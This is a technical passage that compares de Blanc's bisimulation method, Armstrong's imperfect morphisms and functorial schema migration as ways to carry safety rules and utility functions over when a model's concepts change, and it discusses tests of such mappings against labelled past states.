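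Each model in de Blanc's method has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, it receives an action, moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading, with probabilities for both. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map ψ in the other direction, each of which may send a state to a probability distribution. It chooses them to minimise

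Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D sums the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the columns, which measure how badly the second matrix predicts the first. The first sum is small if one can predict the new model by translating its state to the old model, taking a step there and translating back. The whole expression is zero when each model simulates the other perfectly, so the method looks for an approximate bisimulation. A utility function U on old states then becomes U ∘ φ, the average of the old utilities weighted by φ.

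De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then learns it has five. The best φ maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the second and fourth new locations to the second and third old ones. It divides the middle location almost equally between those two. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the agent's goal.

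A safety rule is a utility function U with the value 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. If φ sends every new state to a single old state, U ∘ φ gives the preimage of the safe states. Otherwise U ∘ φ can take values between 0 and 1, and the engineers need a threshold. For example, if the second old location had a hole in the floor, the new middle location would score about 0.5. Accepting only states that score 1 would forbid the middle location.

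De Blanc says the method has an "ad-hoc character". It covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. The search also found several local optima, and the reported map is the best of ten runs. Both models must have the same sensors and actions, which limits the method but also gives it information that a schema mapping lacks. If the core and the wall have separate sensors, a φ that swaps them predicts the wrong readings and scores badly. But the method treats two states as interchangeable if they give the same readings and respond alike to every action, even if a river that no sensor monitors is poisoned in only one of them.

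#### Armstrong's imperfect morphisms

Stuart Armstrong's *Generalised models* defines a model by its features and a probability distribution Q over possible worlds, each of which assigns a value to every feature. A relation connects worlds in one model with worlds in another. It is a perfect match, or Q-preserving, if some joint distribution over related pairs has the two models' distributions as its marginals. Armstrong also allows imperfect matches because some models, such as Newtonian mechanics and relativity, agree only approximately.

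The misfit L(r) is the smallest total change to the two distributions that would make the match perfect:

L(r) = min (‖Q₀ − Q₀′‖₁ + ‖Q₁ − Q₁′‖₁),

where the minimum is over all pairs Q₀′, Q₁′ for which r is Q-preserving. Suppose 90% of tanks are stable and 10% unstable, while 80% have low gas, 15% medium and 5% high. Let r relate "stable" to low and medium gas, and "unstable" to medium and high. A third of the medium tanks must then be unstable, and everything adds up, so L(r) = 0. If instead 5% had medium gas and 15% high, there would be too few unstable tanks to match the high ones. Moving 5% of the old probability from "stable" to "unstable" would repair this, and L(r) would be 0.1.

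Even a misfit of zero does not determine how the safety rule should carry over, because a tank with medium gas may be stable or unstable. The existential image accepts medium gas because some of those tanks are stable, while the universal image accepts only low gas, where all tanks are stable. As with merged variables, only the universal image is sound.

Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, suggests using L(r) to measure how severe a change of concepts is, but notes that it may be low because the models disagree only in unlikely situations. That makes it a poor measure for safety. If the old and new models disagree only about a state with a probability of one in 10,000, L(r) is negligible even if that state is an explosion.

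The misfit L(r) can still detect some swaps. Suppose the core is hotter than the wall 90% of the time in both models. The swapped relation matches these states with ones where the wall is hotter, so L(r) is at least 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. If the two temperatures had the same pattern of values, the swap's misfit would be zero.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a category theorist, argues that nobody has yet identified the right class of morphisms. The post suggests replacing the relation with a joint distribution, because a relation can only allow or forbid a pair of worlds, while the models use probabilities. Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, acknowledge that the formalism doesn't integrate features well and doesn't integrate improvements to Q.

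| | Strict functor | De Blanc | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the match? | an engineer | a search over φ and ψ | an engineer |
| What may one state match? | exactly one state, once the mapping determines a map of states | a probability distribution over states | any number of states |
| What does a safety rule become? | an exact translation | a score from 0 to 1 | an upper and a lower bound |
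| What happens over several versions? | mappings compose exactly | maps compose, but the result may not be the best direct map | misfits at most add up, if every possible world has a possible match |
| What evidence does it use? | equations and types | predicted sensor readings | probabilities of worlds |

A strict functor cannot describe approximate matches, but its translations are exact and a prover can check them. The other two methods can describe the change from stability to gas levels, but neither migrates databases, and both need probabilities that a schema does not contain. Engineers could combine the methods by using a functor for the columns that have kept their meaning and a relation for the few that have not.

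### The case for writing the mapping down

Defenders of functorial migration can reply that rewriting rules informally involves the same choices but makes them harder to see. Suppose 40 of a plant's 200 safety rules mention `temp`. Engineers who rewrite them by hand must decide 40 times what should replace it. Their decisions may be inconsistent, and few people will compare the documents that contain them. A mapping specifies the replacement in one line, which a reviewer can question, and correcting that line corrects the replacement in all 40 rules.

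Daimler and Wisnesky note that computer scientists have long urged practitioners to express as much of data quality as possible in formal constraints, partly for conceptual clarity. But mainstream data transformation tools either do not support expressive constraints or use them only internally.

This is a good reason to prefer an explicit mapping to an informal rewrite, but it doesn't make the mapping correct. An error in the line for `temp` makes all 40 rules wrong. A single line can also be too rigid, for example when upper and lower limits need different expressions. Inspection works only if the reviewer knows what the columns mean. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake in `t1 -> t2`, but one of Pérez and Spivak's sentences would make it obvious.

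### Tests on past states

Engineers can also test a mapping against past states that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They run the old rule on the old model's description of each state and the new rule on the new model's description. For the rule "no core is above 80" and the swapped mapping, the results might be as follows.

| Core | Wall | Label | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
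| 70 | 65 | safe | passes | passes |
| 84 | 70 | unsafe | fails | passes |
| 75 | 83 | safe | passes | fails |
| 86 | 82 | unsafe | fails | fails |

The second and third states reveal the error. If the old and new rules agree with each other but not with the label, the mapping may be correct and the original rule wrong, so an exact translation has preserved the mistake.

The two descriptions of each state must come from separate measurements. If the engineers use Delta to compute the old description from the new one, the satisfaction condition guarantees that the two rules agree even when the mapping is wrong, so the test would confirm only that the software works.

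The choice of states also matters, because only tanks with one temperature above 80 °C and the other at or below it can reveal the swap. A well-run plant may have no such records, but engineers can add records from accidents or simulated states near each limit. They can also test the columns directly and safely, for example by warming the wall of an empty tank and checking which column's values rise first.

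When a concept has been redefined, we can use the labels to test the relation r between the models. The universal image includes low gas only because r doesn't link low gas to "unstable". A single tank with low gas that looked unstable would show that r is missing this link and that the new rule is unsound. Finding no such tank is weaker evidence, because even if 60 randomly chosen tanks with low gas all looked stable, the true rate of exceptions could still be 5%. At that rate, about 1 in 20 samples of that size would contain no exceptions.
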